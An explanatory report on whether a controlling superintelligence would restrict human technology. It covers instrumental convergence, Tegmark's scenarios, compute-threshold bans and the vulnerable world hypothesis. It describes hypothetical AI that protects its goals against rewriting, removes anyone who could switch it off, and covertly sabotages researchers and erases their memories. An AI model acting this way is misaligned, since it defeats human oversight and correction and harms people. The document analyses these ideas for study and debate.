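# Would a controlling superintelligence restrict human technological development?

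## The question and the ideas it rests on

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. No one has built one, but philosophers and AI researchers have written a good deal about how one might behave if it governed people. It would have to decide what people may invent. It might forbid some technologies, keep others to itself, or hand over everything it knows. People could also end up with less technology if they confined the machine and made it work for them, since careful owners might refuse to use inventions they could not check.

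The answer depends mostly on what the controlling superintelligence wants, which its intelligence does not determine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. A superintelligence that wanted only to prevent a second superintelligence would therefore have no objection to a new cancer drug. One that wanted to keep people alive might stop them from engineering viruses. One that valued people's sense of achievement might solve a scientific problem and then leave them to solve it for themselves.

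"Want" is shorthand here. It means that the machine chooses actions that bring about some outcomes rather than others, and implies nothing about feelings.

### Superintelligence and singletons

The *superintelligence survey* from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI risk, describes superintelligence as "general intelligence far beyond human level". To meet that standard, an AI would have to surpass people both broadly and by a wide margin. AI as of December 2026 does not, though it has overtaken people in some fields. The strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

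A controlling superintelligence is one with the power to decide what people may do and to enforce those decisions, whether or not it uses that power.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the broader term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. So would a superintelligent machine, if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. People living under it might hardly notice, because it could enforce a few background conditions and leave the rest of life alone.

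The most important feature of a singleton for technology is that no society lies outside its control. When one country bans a useful invention, other countries go on using it. The invention comes back over the border, some citizens emigrate, and the country may fall so far behind that it has to change its policy. Bostrom counts processes like these among the protections that would fail under a bad singleton. A mistaken ban could then last as long as the ruler did, and with good enough surveillance that might be forever. An attraction of the same monopoly is that it could end arms races that separate states cannot end by themselves.

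### Why a ruler would guard its position

Without knowing a controlling superintelligence's final goal, we could still guess some of the things it would need along the way. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Drivers have many destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel. That comparison comes from *Instrumental Convergence*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be disastrous. The idea is older than the book, and *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) traces the standard account to papers by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012.

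The reasoning is easiest to follow with a pointless final goal. Suppose a machine's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can.

- If someone destroys it, the calculation stops, so it has a reason to survive.
- If someone rewrites it to care about gardening, the calculation also stops. It therefore has a reason to protect its goals, and Bostrom thinks this reason goes deeper than survival for software, which can copy itself and lose one body without much harm.
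- More computers mean more digits, so it has a reason to gather resources.
- Anyone who could switch it off, rewrite it or compete for those computers stands in the way, so it has a reason to remove threats.

Every step of the argument also holds if the goal is curing disease rather than calculating pi. A modest goal does not obviously help either. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking did not interfere with any of its goals.

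A second superintelligence is the human invention that most threatens a controlling superintelligence, because it could destroy the first or force it to share the available resources. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that the matter would be urgent, because people, rather than the existing superintelligence, would determine when the rival arrived.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent singleton would have reason to perfect any technology that helped it to shape the world. In a footnote, he also lists reasons it might leave a technology undeveloped. It might have no use for the technology, or developing it might take too many resources. Its final goal or an earlier commitment might also rule out that line of research. The reason most relevant to human inventors is instability. A singleton unsure of its hold on power might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if they had good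 uses, and easily made weapons that would wreak havoc if its government collapsed.

If both halves of that argument hold, the gap between the ruler's technology and human technology would probably widen, because the ruler's would keep advancing while human technology stopped wherever it began to endanger the ruler. How much human technology this would rule out depends on how vulnerable the ruler is. A machine so far ahead that nothing people built could hurt it would have no security reason to ban anything.

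One critic of this argument, Thorstad (2026), separates three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that are often made together: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The first claim does not establish the others. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that the machine would care so little about its effects on people that it would accept ruining them to gain power.

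Thorstad examines the best-known mathematical attempt to close the gap, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In a simple version, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state with no exit. If the agent values shutdown at 3, the best states on the left at 2 and the best on the right at 1, it shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state in either room makes the agent enter that room instead. Turner and colleagues proved that, across all such reshufflings of the values, at least as many lead the agent to enter a room as to shut down, because the rooms offer more options.

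Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with a large sealed network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorem favours entering it. He argues that either most agents would enter it, so the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, so counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. He also points out that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on reshuffled versions of them.

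In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would then be more likely than chance to make. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to luck, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

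These objections apply most strongly to predictions that a machine would seize power, which a controlling superintelligence already has. Keeping power can be far easier than taking it, and a ruler might give up almost nothing by banning people from building a rival, even if it had the scruples Thorstad describes. Gallow's result also supports expecting restrictions, since a bias towards keeping its desires gives a ruler some reason to stop people from acquiring the means to rewrite it. However, the result concerns a machine with random desires, which a ruler that people had designed with care would not have.

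The case for a narrow prohibition is fairly strong, but the case for a broad one is much weaker. Holding humanity at the level of the steam engine would sacrifice an enormous amount of human welfare, and a ruler that cared about people might accept some danger to itself instead. A ruler that cared nothing for people would not mind the sacrifice, but it would also have little reason to keep them alive. The case for a broad prohibition therefore needs another premise, such as that the ruler values human survival and very little else about human life, or that a wide range of ordinary technologies could bring it down.

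### Three kinds of limit

People can end up without a technology for quite different reasons, and arguments about AI rulers often run them together.

Under a **prohibition**, the ruler stops people from developing or using something. For example, a town that bans wood-burning stoves will fine residents for lighting them, even though the residents know how to build them.

Under **withholding**, the ruler has a technology and does not share it. For example, a bakery may sell its bread but keep the recipe secret, while customers remain free to experiment at home. A superintelligence could likewise cure a disease without explaining how, or it could withhold the cure as well.

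People can also limit themselves because they distrust the source. Someone who finds a memory stick in a car park may decide not to plug it in, even though it may be harmless, because they cannot tell. The equivalent for superintelligence is the understand-and-build rule, under which people use an AI's invention only if they can understand it and build it themselves.

People would have to overcome each of these limits differently, though the limits may look identical from the outside, since in each case the city has no fusion reactor. Under a prohibition, people have to change the ruler's mind or escape its reach. If the ruler only withholds a discovery, they are free to make it on their own, however long that takes. If they have set the limit themselves, they can lift it by finding a better way to check what the machine has made or by deciding to take the risk. A ruler can also combine these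 limits. If it keeps a discovery secret and quietly steers human scientists away from it, it is prohibiting research as well as withholding knowledge.

### Two meanings of "cannot be understood"

One common reason for limiting a technology is that nobody can understand it. That can mean two things, and they support different limits.

People may not understand the technology a superintelligence gives them. Few airline passengers could explain a jet engine, but they rely on engineers who can. For a superintelligence's inventions there might be no such engineers, so trusting an invention would mean trusting the superintelligence that designed it. That is a reason for people to limit themselves. It might also be a reason for a well-meaning superintelligence to withhold technology that people would misuse through ignorance.

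Alternatively, the ruler may not understand the technology well enough to judge it. A king who cannot tell whether a new machine will enrich his kingdom or overturn it may ban it to be safe. This argument for a ban is much weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence, which would usually understand a human invention better than its inventors did. It might not understand a design produced by another superintelligence, however. It might also understand every part of a device and still be unable to predict what millions of people would do with it, but it could reduce that uncertainty with small trials before resorting to a ban.

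### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve possible futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and much of the later discussion uses his names for them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in one sentence. The table below sorts them by who rules and what happens to technology. "Cyborgs" are people with machine parts, and "uploads" are human minds that run on computers.

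| Scenario | Who is in control | What happens to technology |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | No single ruler; people, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences respect property rights | Advances enormously, mostly in the machines' hands |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI, openly | The AI supplies it generously and enforces strict rules |
| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploads | Everyone shares designs freely; no superintelligence exists |
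| Gatekeeper | People, except that an AI blocks any rival to itself | Useful robots abound, but progress stops short of superintelligence |
| Protector god | A hidden AI; people feel in charge | People have less than the AI has discovered |
| Enslaved god | The people who confine the AI | Extraordinary inventions, for good or ill |
| Conquerors | AI | Belongs to the AI alone; humanity is gone |
| Descendants | AIs, after people gradually die out | Passes to the AIs |
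| Zookeeper | One AI, which keeps some people as if in a zoo | Belongs to the AI |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | The state bans certain AI research |
| Reversion | People in pre-technological communities | People give up modern technology |
| Self-destruction | Nobody | Ends with humanity, before superintelligence arrives |

Three of these futures (conquerors, descendants and self-destruction) leave no humans whose inventions a ruler could restrict. In two others (1984 and reversion), technological development stops, but no machine is in charge at the end. The following sections examine the gatekeeper, the protector god, the benevolent dictator and the enslaved god, which this report calls "confined superintelligence". They also cover human rulers who blocked technology, the limits on access to the strongest AI models in 2026, and the AI nanny, a temporary guardian that the AI researcher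 Ben Goertzel proposed in 2011.

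## A superintelligence that forbids only a rival

The gatekeeper Tegmark describes in *Life 3.0* is close to the least restrictive form a controlling superintelligence could take. Its one goal is to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence, while interfering as little as necessary. It has no policy on medicine, farming, guns or space travel. People still govern themselves, and Tegmark pictures them doing so in his egalitarian utopia, where robots do nearly all the work. He credits the idea to the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who later proposed that governments do a similar job without such a machine.

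The builders would have to fix this goal so firmly that it survived while the machine improved itself into a superintelligence. The gatekeeper would then use the least intrusive surveillance it could devise to watch for attempts to build a rival. It might start by spreading praise for human self-determination. If some researchers carried on, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. Tegmark's example is nanotechnology that discreetly erases their progress from their computers and their brains, so that they might never learn they had been stopped.

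Many people would rather receive a letter forbidding the project than lose part of their memory. Tegmark's example therefore depends on a measure of interference that counts disruption to society but gives little weight to the effect on one researcher's mind. A machine designed with another measure would behave differently.

They would also have to decide how sure the gatekeeper needs to be. If it accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a rival appearing per century, it could probably leave most laboratories alone, but if it accepted no chance, it could always find another precaution to take, like the paperclip maker that never stops checking its count.

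In Conn's summary, people in this world also have plenty of helper robots with slightly less than human intelligence, and some people are cyborgs, but technological progress is "forever stymied". In the book, Tegmark attributes that phrase to the gatekeeper's critics. He also allows that people might stay in charge under a gatekeeper even as life spreads through the cosmos. The critics are right only if some important technologies are out of reach without a superintelligence's help. In Tegmark's example, the gatekeeper might trap humanity in the Solar System forever if space settlement needs that help.

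The other drawback he names is that the gatekeeper would do nothing to prevent great suffering, or even human extinction, as long as nobody was building a rival. It would presumably also keep its discoveries and technology to itself, since sharing cures would not help prevent a second superintelligence.

### What would count as a rival

A ban on one invention can restrict many other technologies if they could also lead to that invention. AI research is the obvious example, and even there it is hard to decide what to forbid. A single robot slightly less intelligent than a person threatens nobody, but ten million of them, sharing everything they learn, might outperform any human institution. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, similarly describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could together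 outcompete humanity. A controlling superintelligence that took this view would have to limit how many helper robots people owned, or how closely the robots could cooperate.

Computer chips come next, because a rival would need them to run. The gatekeeper could cap the speed of chips, limit how many anyone may connect, or monitor how people use them.

Mind uploading could also produce a rival superintelligence. In *Manna*, the 2003 Marshall Brain novel from which Tegmark takes his egalitarian utopia, some characters live almost entirely in virtual reality while machines look after their bodies. Tegmark thinks the natural next step is to upload the mind and do away with the brain as well. He sees no clear obstacle to then enlarging such a mind until it could improve itself without limit. To prevent this, a gatekeeper would have to either forbid uploading, which might extend people's lives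 enormously, or restrict how large and fast an uploaded mind could become.

Brain enhancement raises the same problem. People in *Manna* wear implants that connect their brains to a shared network, and Tegmark suggests that this network might become superintelligent. An implant that restores a dementia patient's memory could share most of its parts with one that doubles a healthy physicist's. The gatekeeper could allow both and still forbid the physicist a tenth upgrade, but it would then be limiting how intelligent a person may become.

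A superintelligence would not need to close a whole field of research to prevent a rival. If it knew exactly which step was dangerous, it could allow all the work leading up to that step. If it were unsure, it would have to stop people much earlier, and the work it forbade as a precaution might include most of the useful inventions.

### How cheaper computing could widen the ban

Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. The usual measure of the effort is the number of arithmetic operations. Training that takes a very large number of operations needs a very large data centre, which is easy to find, so a gatekeeper could watch those buildings and ignore everybody else. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations.

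*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of training operations needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. It places 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores on 38 tests. Among models built to the same recipe, multiplying the training operations by *e* (about 2.7) added about 0.168 units of capability. Better methods added about 0.297 units a year at a fixed number of operations. To get that yearly gain from extra computation alone, a developer would have to multiply the operations by *e* to the power 0.297/0.168, which is about six.

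Suppose that training a rival would take 10²⁸ operations today. The table shows what happens on that trend and on the slower threefold trend in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The single card in the table does 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a tenth of the speed of an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

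| Years from now | Operations needed (sixfold fall) | Time on one card | Operations needed (threefold fall) | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁸ | 3.2 million years | 10²⁸ | 3.2 million years |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | about 400 years | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | about 13,000 years |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | about 19 days | 1.7 × 10²³ | about 54 years |

If the faster trend continued, a gatekeeper that began by watching the biggest data centres would have to worry about ordinary desktop computers within a decade.

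This illustration rests on several shaky assumptions. The starting figure of 10²⁸ is invented, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. The table assumes that the card runs nonstop at full speed and has enough memory for the job, which it might well lack. It also ignores improvements in the card itself, which would make the gatekeeper's task harder. The sixfold rate is very uncertain because Ho and colleagues had usable data on only three model families, which gave them a range from no fall at all to a fiftyfold fall each year. After five years at the fiftyfold rate, the card could finish the job in under four days.

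No such trend can last forever, either. If the sixfold fall continued for twenty years, one card could train a superintelligence in about three hundredths of a second. That is absurd, so training must require some minimum number of operations. If that minimum were 10²⁴, one card would always need about 300 years, and the gatekeeper could stop worrying about desktops. It would still have to watch for warehouses with ten thousand cards, which together could finish in under two weeks.

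Ho and colleagues also assumed that the rate is the same for small and large training runs, but they lacked the data to check this, and it is probably wrong. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), efficiency has improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers at the frontier of computing, and by far less for small developers. Someone with one card would then be much further behind than the table implies. The same paper suggests that a limit on computing could slow the search for better methods, because many of the best ones help only in large runs. The gatekeeper's ban on large runs would then slow the progress that might otherwise lead it to widen the ban.

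Limiting people to small computers may not prevent a rival for long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that past progress has favoured large runs, but that a lasting shortage of computing might push researchers towards methods that make better use of small ones. If a gatekeeper ruled for centuries, people would have a strong reason to develop such methods.

As the computing power needed to create a rival fell, the gatekeeper could take powerful computers away from people, which would also end a great deal of ordinary science and entertainment. It could forbid research into more efficient methods. Or it could leave computers unrestricted but watch them all closely, and step in only when someone ran a forbidden program. For a machine that wants to disrupt as little as possible, the last option looks best. People would lose privacy but keep their laptops. If the surveillance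 was good enough, cheaper computing would greatly expand it while adding very little to what was prohibited.

### Bans that people enforce

Human governments could try to prevent superintelligence. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a worldwide surveillance state bans advanced AI research and deletes the idea of superintelligence from official records, so most citizens do not know what they are missing. He thinks such a state is the only workable way to make humanity give up technology broadly, since countries that kept a powerful technology would eventually take over the ones that gave it up. His example is the First Opium War, in which Britain defeated China, where gunpowder had been invented but firearms had been developed less aggressively.

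Older police states usually collapsed, but Tegmark thinks modern surveillance could keep one going for millennia. A former officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, recalled that he could tap only forty phones at a time. A modern state could record every call and card payment and have software pick out the troublemakers.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban, think it could be far milder. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they argue that banning one more technology would not bring totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties did not. Building a leading AI takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could concentrate on data centres and most people would barely notice. Chatbots and self-driving cars could stay, according to *Can a technology really be stopped?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, and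 medical AI could be exempt if it had proper oversight and avoided dangerous generality.

They write that in ten years a consumer laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if people keep improving chips and algorithms, so they propose stopping those improvements now. Their disagreement with Tegmark is therefore smaller than it looks. He describes a world that gives up technology broadly, while they describe one that stops a single technology while it still needs conspicuous equipment. If they are right about the laptops, this narrower restriction is possible only for a limited time, and it has to include a ban on the research that would end that period.

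Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, worked this out in detail in a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Anyone training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval, accepts monitoring and may use only methods on an approved list.
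- Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

The chip limit backs up the training limit, because sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Both limits are strict by the standards of existing AI. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a similar model from scratch, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows where the danger begins. A gatekeeper would presumably have a better idea and could set higher limits.

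A fixed threshold would not by itself prevent a rival for long. On the sixfold trend in the table, the operations needed for a rival would drop below the banned level in about five years and below the monitored level in under eight. On the threefold trend, these drops would take about eight and thirteen years. A single discovery could also eliminate much of that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

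For this reason, their treaty would restrict research as well as hardware. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say that monitoring everyone's home computer would be worse. They believe inspectors could enforce the rule through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That number would be hard to keep small for centuries, but they do not want the treaty to last that long. It would end once researchers had a long record of successfully making AI do what people intend, and the world had dealt with other dangers such as misuse.

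*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) instead proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, enforced by law and by security features built into the chips. The cap on running AI matters because a model of modest ability might become dangerous if run very fast. Aguirre wants to keep out systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He argues that tools without that combination could still transform medicine and speed up science. This is a good reason to doubt that progress under a gatekeeper would stop altogether.

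The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, which Miotti calls the first such bill in the world. On 23 September, US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bernie Sanders, had already asked Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty that would also pause advanced AI, according to Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026).

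Any law that relies on counting operations will need regular revision. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of them were among the most capable models in the world. The company had earlier backed 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation, but it has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That threshold is for oversight and does not ban anything, but a ban based on operation counts would also need regular revision.

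A human ban is less precise than a gatekeeper and easier to evade. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. But people can repeal a human ban, which is a great advantage. They could not remove Tegmark's gatekeeper, because doing so would clear the way for a rival, which the gatekeeper exists to prevent.

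### Would the gatekeeper build its own successor?

A gatekeeper might have to apply its rule to itself, because an improved version of it would be another superintelligence and might not share its goal. The economist Jakub Growiec (2026) suggests that a superintelligence of any kind might avoid building a cleverer one, which could become its mortal enemy, and instead only copy its existing code and acquire more computers. Many writers expect the opposite, that a superintelligence would build a cleverer machine, which would then build one cleverer still.

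In his view, much depends on how well the machine understands its own goals. People cannot fully explain what they want or how their brains produce those wants. A machine in the same position could not check that its successor wanted the same things. If it did understand itself, it might find a way to improve safely.

Tegmark assumes that the gatekeeper keeps its goal while it improves. If Growiec's cautious machine is more realistic, the gatekeeper would avoid changing its own design while people kept inventing. Its lead, which allows it to be so lenient, would shrink. Extra computers might be enough to preserve that lead. If they were not, the gatekeeper might extend its ban to technologies unrelated to AI, such as encryption it could not break or shielding it could not see through.

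### Permanent stagnation as a catastrophe

The gatekeeper's rule could count as an existential catastrophe even if it kept everyone alive and free. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or anything else that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential for desirable development. One type is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible.

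Bostrom's reasoning rests on how large the future could be. If a billion people were alive on Earth at any time for the next billion years, they would live a total of 10¹⁸ years. His lower estimate for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10³⁴ years. A civilization stuck on Earth would have only one part in 10¹⁶ of the life it could have had. By that count, losing the rest is almost as bad as extinction, even if everyone on Earth is happy.

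A defender of the gatekeeper could answer that no one is harmed when a possible life never begins, and that a long, free and comfortable human history is a success by any ordinary standard. Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on adding up possible lives, which many philosophers refuse to do.

The defender could also accept Bostrom's arithmetic but deny that the gatekeeper causes stagnation, since it forbids only one invention. People with good tools, nearly human robots and unlimited time might settle other stars without a superintelligence, only more slowly. Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, slower settlement loses little as long as people get there eventually.

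To compare the two worlds, let *p* be the chance that, without a gatekeeper, a superintelligence destroys everything of value. Let *v* be the value of a future under the gatekeeper, as a fraction of the best possible one, and let *q* be the chance that people under the gatekeeper die out in some other way. If a future without the gatekeeper is as good as possible whenever it avoids destruction, the gatekeeper is the better choice when

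*v* × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

If *p* is 50 per cent and *q* is 20 per cent, a gatekeeper is the better choice when its future is worth more than 62.5 per cent of the best one. Its future could quite possibly be worth that much if people can settle the stars by themselves. If they cannot, *v* is about 10⁻¹⁶ on Bostrom's figures, and the gatekeeper is the worse choice unless disaster without it is practically certain. Nobody knows whether space settlement needs a superintelligence, but for anyone who counts value as Bostrom does, the case for a gatekeeper depends almost entirely on the answer.

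The gatekeeper's indifference also makes *q* larger than it needs to be. Tegmark calculates that even if the chance of an accidental nuclear war were only one in a thousand each year, one would be more than 99.99 per cent likely within 10,000 years. A single war would probably not kill everyone, but the gatekeeper would do nothing to prevent repeated wars. The danger is greater still if Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right. It holds that some future technology will very probably devastate civilization unless governments become much better at preventing such devastation.

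That makes the single goal hard to defend. Anyone able to give a superintelligence a lasting goal could presumably add a second one, such as preventing human extinction, or an instruction to step down after a thousand years. The best defense is that the builders could get each addition wrong, and that a machine with goals for human welfare might start to enforce them. This defense works better against a long list of duties than against an expiry date. Without an expiry date, the gatekeeper would keep enforcing its ban long after people had learned to build a superintelligence safely.

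## A temporary guardian against dangerous inventions

A gatekeeper would not stop people from inventing a weapon that could kill most of them, unless the weapon was a second superintelligence. Whether people need a guardian with wider duties depends on how likely they are to invent such a weapon. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the best-known treatment of this question, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

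### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and atomic bombs possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass.

Szilard would first have tried to keep the discovery secret. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had given no reason, few would have listened. Physics would have kept advancing until any inventive science student could make the same discovery.

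He would then have gone to the government, as he did in reality with Einstein's help. Suppose it banned nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories. It could not explain the ban without giving the secret away. It would have to close university physics departments, and the physicists who lost their jobs would try to guess the reason. Some would guess correctly, and a few of those would tell somebody. Careless employees and spies would also leak the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

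The government could instead restrict the materials needed to build the bombs. Civilization needs metal, but the police could confiscate glass, batteries and magnets, though they would probably get the political support to do so only after a few cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, some people hide their materials, the government responds with on-the-spot executions, paid informers and frequent raids on homes, and many more cities are still lost. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight a nuclear civil war until nobody is able to assemble another bomb. The survivors remember how to build one, so the danger returns as soon as they can make glass and electricity again.

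Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. One in a million of eight billion people is 8,000. If each of them could destroy one city and police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight cities would still be destroyed.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

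- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely for money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

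"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

An easily made weapon is only one thing that can make a world vulnerable. The table gives Bostrom's four main examples. The last column adds suggestions, not found in his paper, about what a guardian would have to do in each case.

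| Example | What goes wrong | What a guardian might have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Almost anyone can destroy a city | Watch everybody, or keep the recipe from everybody |
| Safe first strike | Powerful countries gain by attacking first | Restrain a few governments |
| Worse global warming | Billions of people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Limit or replace an ordinary technology |
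| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment that everyone thought safe turns the planet into another form of matter | Foresee a danger that nobody has noticed |

Bostrom wants to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. Scientists might, for example, avoid laser methods that make uranium easier to enrich and work on detecting disease outbreaks faster. He does not want to halt all technology, because he thinks that is unrealistic and would itself amount to permanent stagnation.

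If some dangers have no good defence, that would only buy time. Bostrom thinks a general solution would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings in real time, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom says very little about the drawbacks and does not claim to settle whether such a system would be worth having.

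With surveillance of this kind, a ruler might have to forbid fewer technologies. A ruler that could not watch people so closely would have to take away their glass to prevent a glass-and-battery bomb. If police could stop anyone who began to assemble one, people could keep their windows and physics departments could stay open.

### Doubts about the vulnerable world

In a 2018 blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government without looking for new dangers. Bostrom had said that the dangers were already well known, but Hanson replies that the future may hold unfamiliar ones. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". It is about as easy to imagine a disaster that only a world government could cause as one that only a world government could prevent, and such unlikely extremes are very hard to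 weigh against each other.

Hanson also complains that he had yet to see anyone produce a series of data showing that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage, as many people believe. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who says that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of how lethal weapons are rose ever faster until the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons came out about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them.

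This is decent evidence against a steady trend, but much weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, which the glass-and-battery bomb would have been. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew a lot about explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. Nuclear weapons are therefore scarce for reasons other than the price of energy, and nobody could have known those reasons before doing the physics.

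Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated in magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole landscape alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a lot of chemistry, and then it would be easy to do. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example does not need to be exact to show that a long safe history is poor evidence of future safety when a danger appears only once people understand enough to cause it.

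Nielsen thinks Earth could lie anywhere between this planet and a "friendly world", where people are extremely unlikely ever to find a technology that makes ruin nearly inevitable. Nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every possible future technology, and the danger of each depends on what else people have by then. For most of his life, Nielsen believed that scientists should press ahead, with limits only on plainly harmful uses. He now doubts that this will always be right, but he is extremely reluctant to accept the surveillance Bostrom describes. He would like researchers to find out whether a system could detect catastrophic plans and still guarantee people at least as much liberty as they have today.

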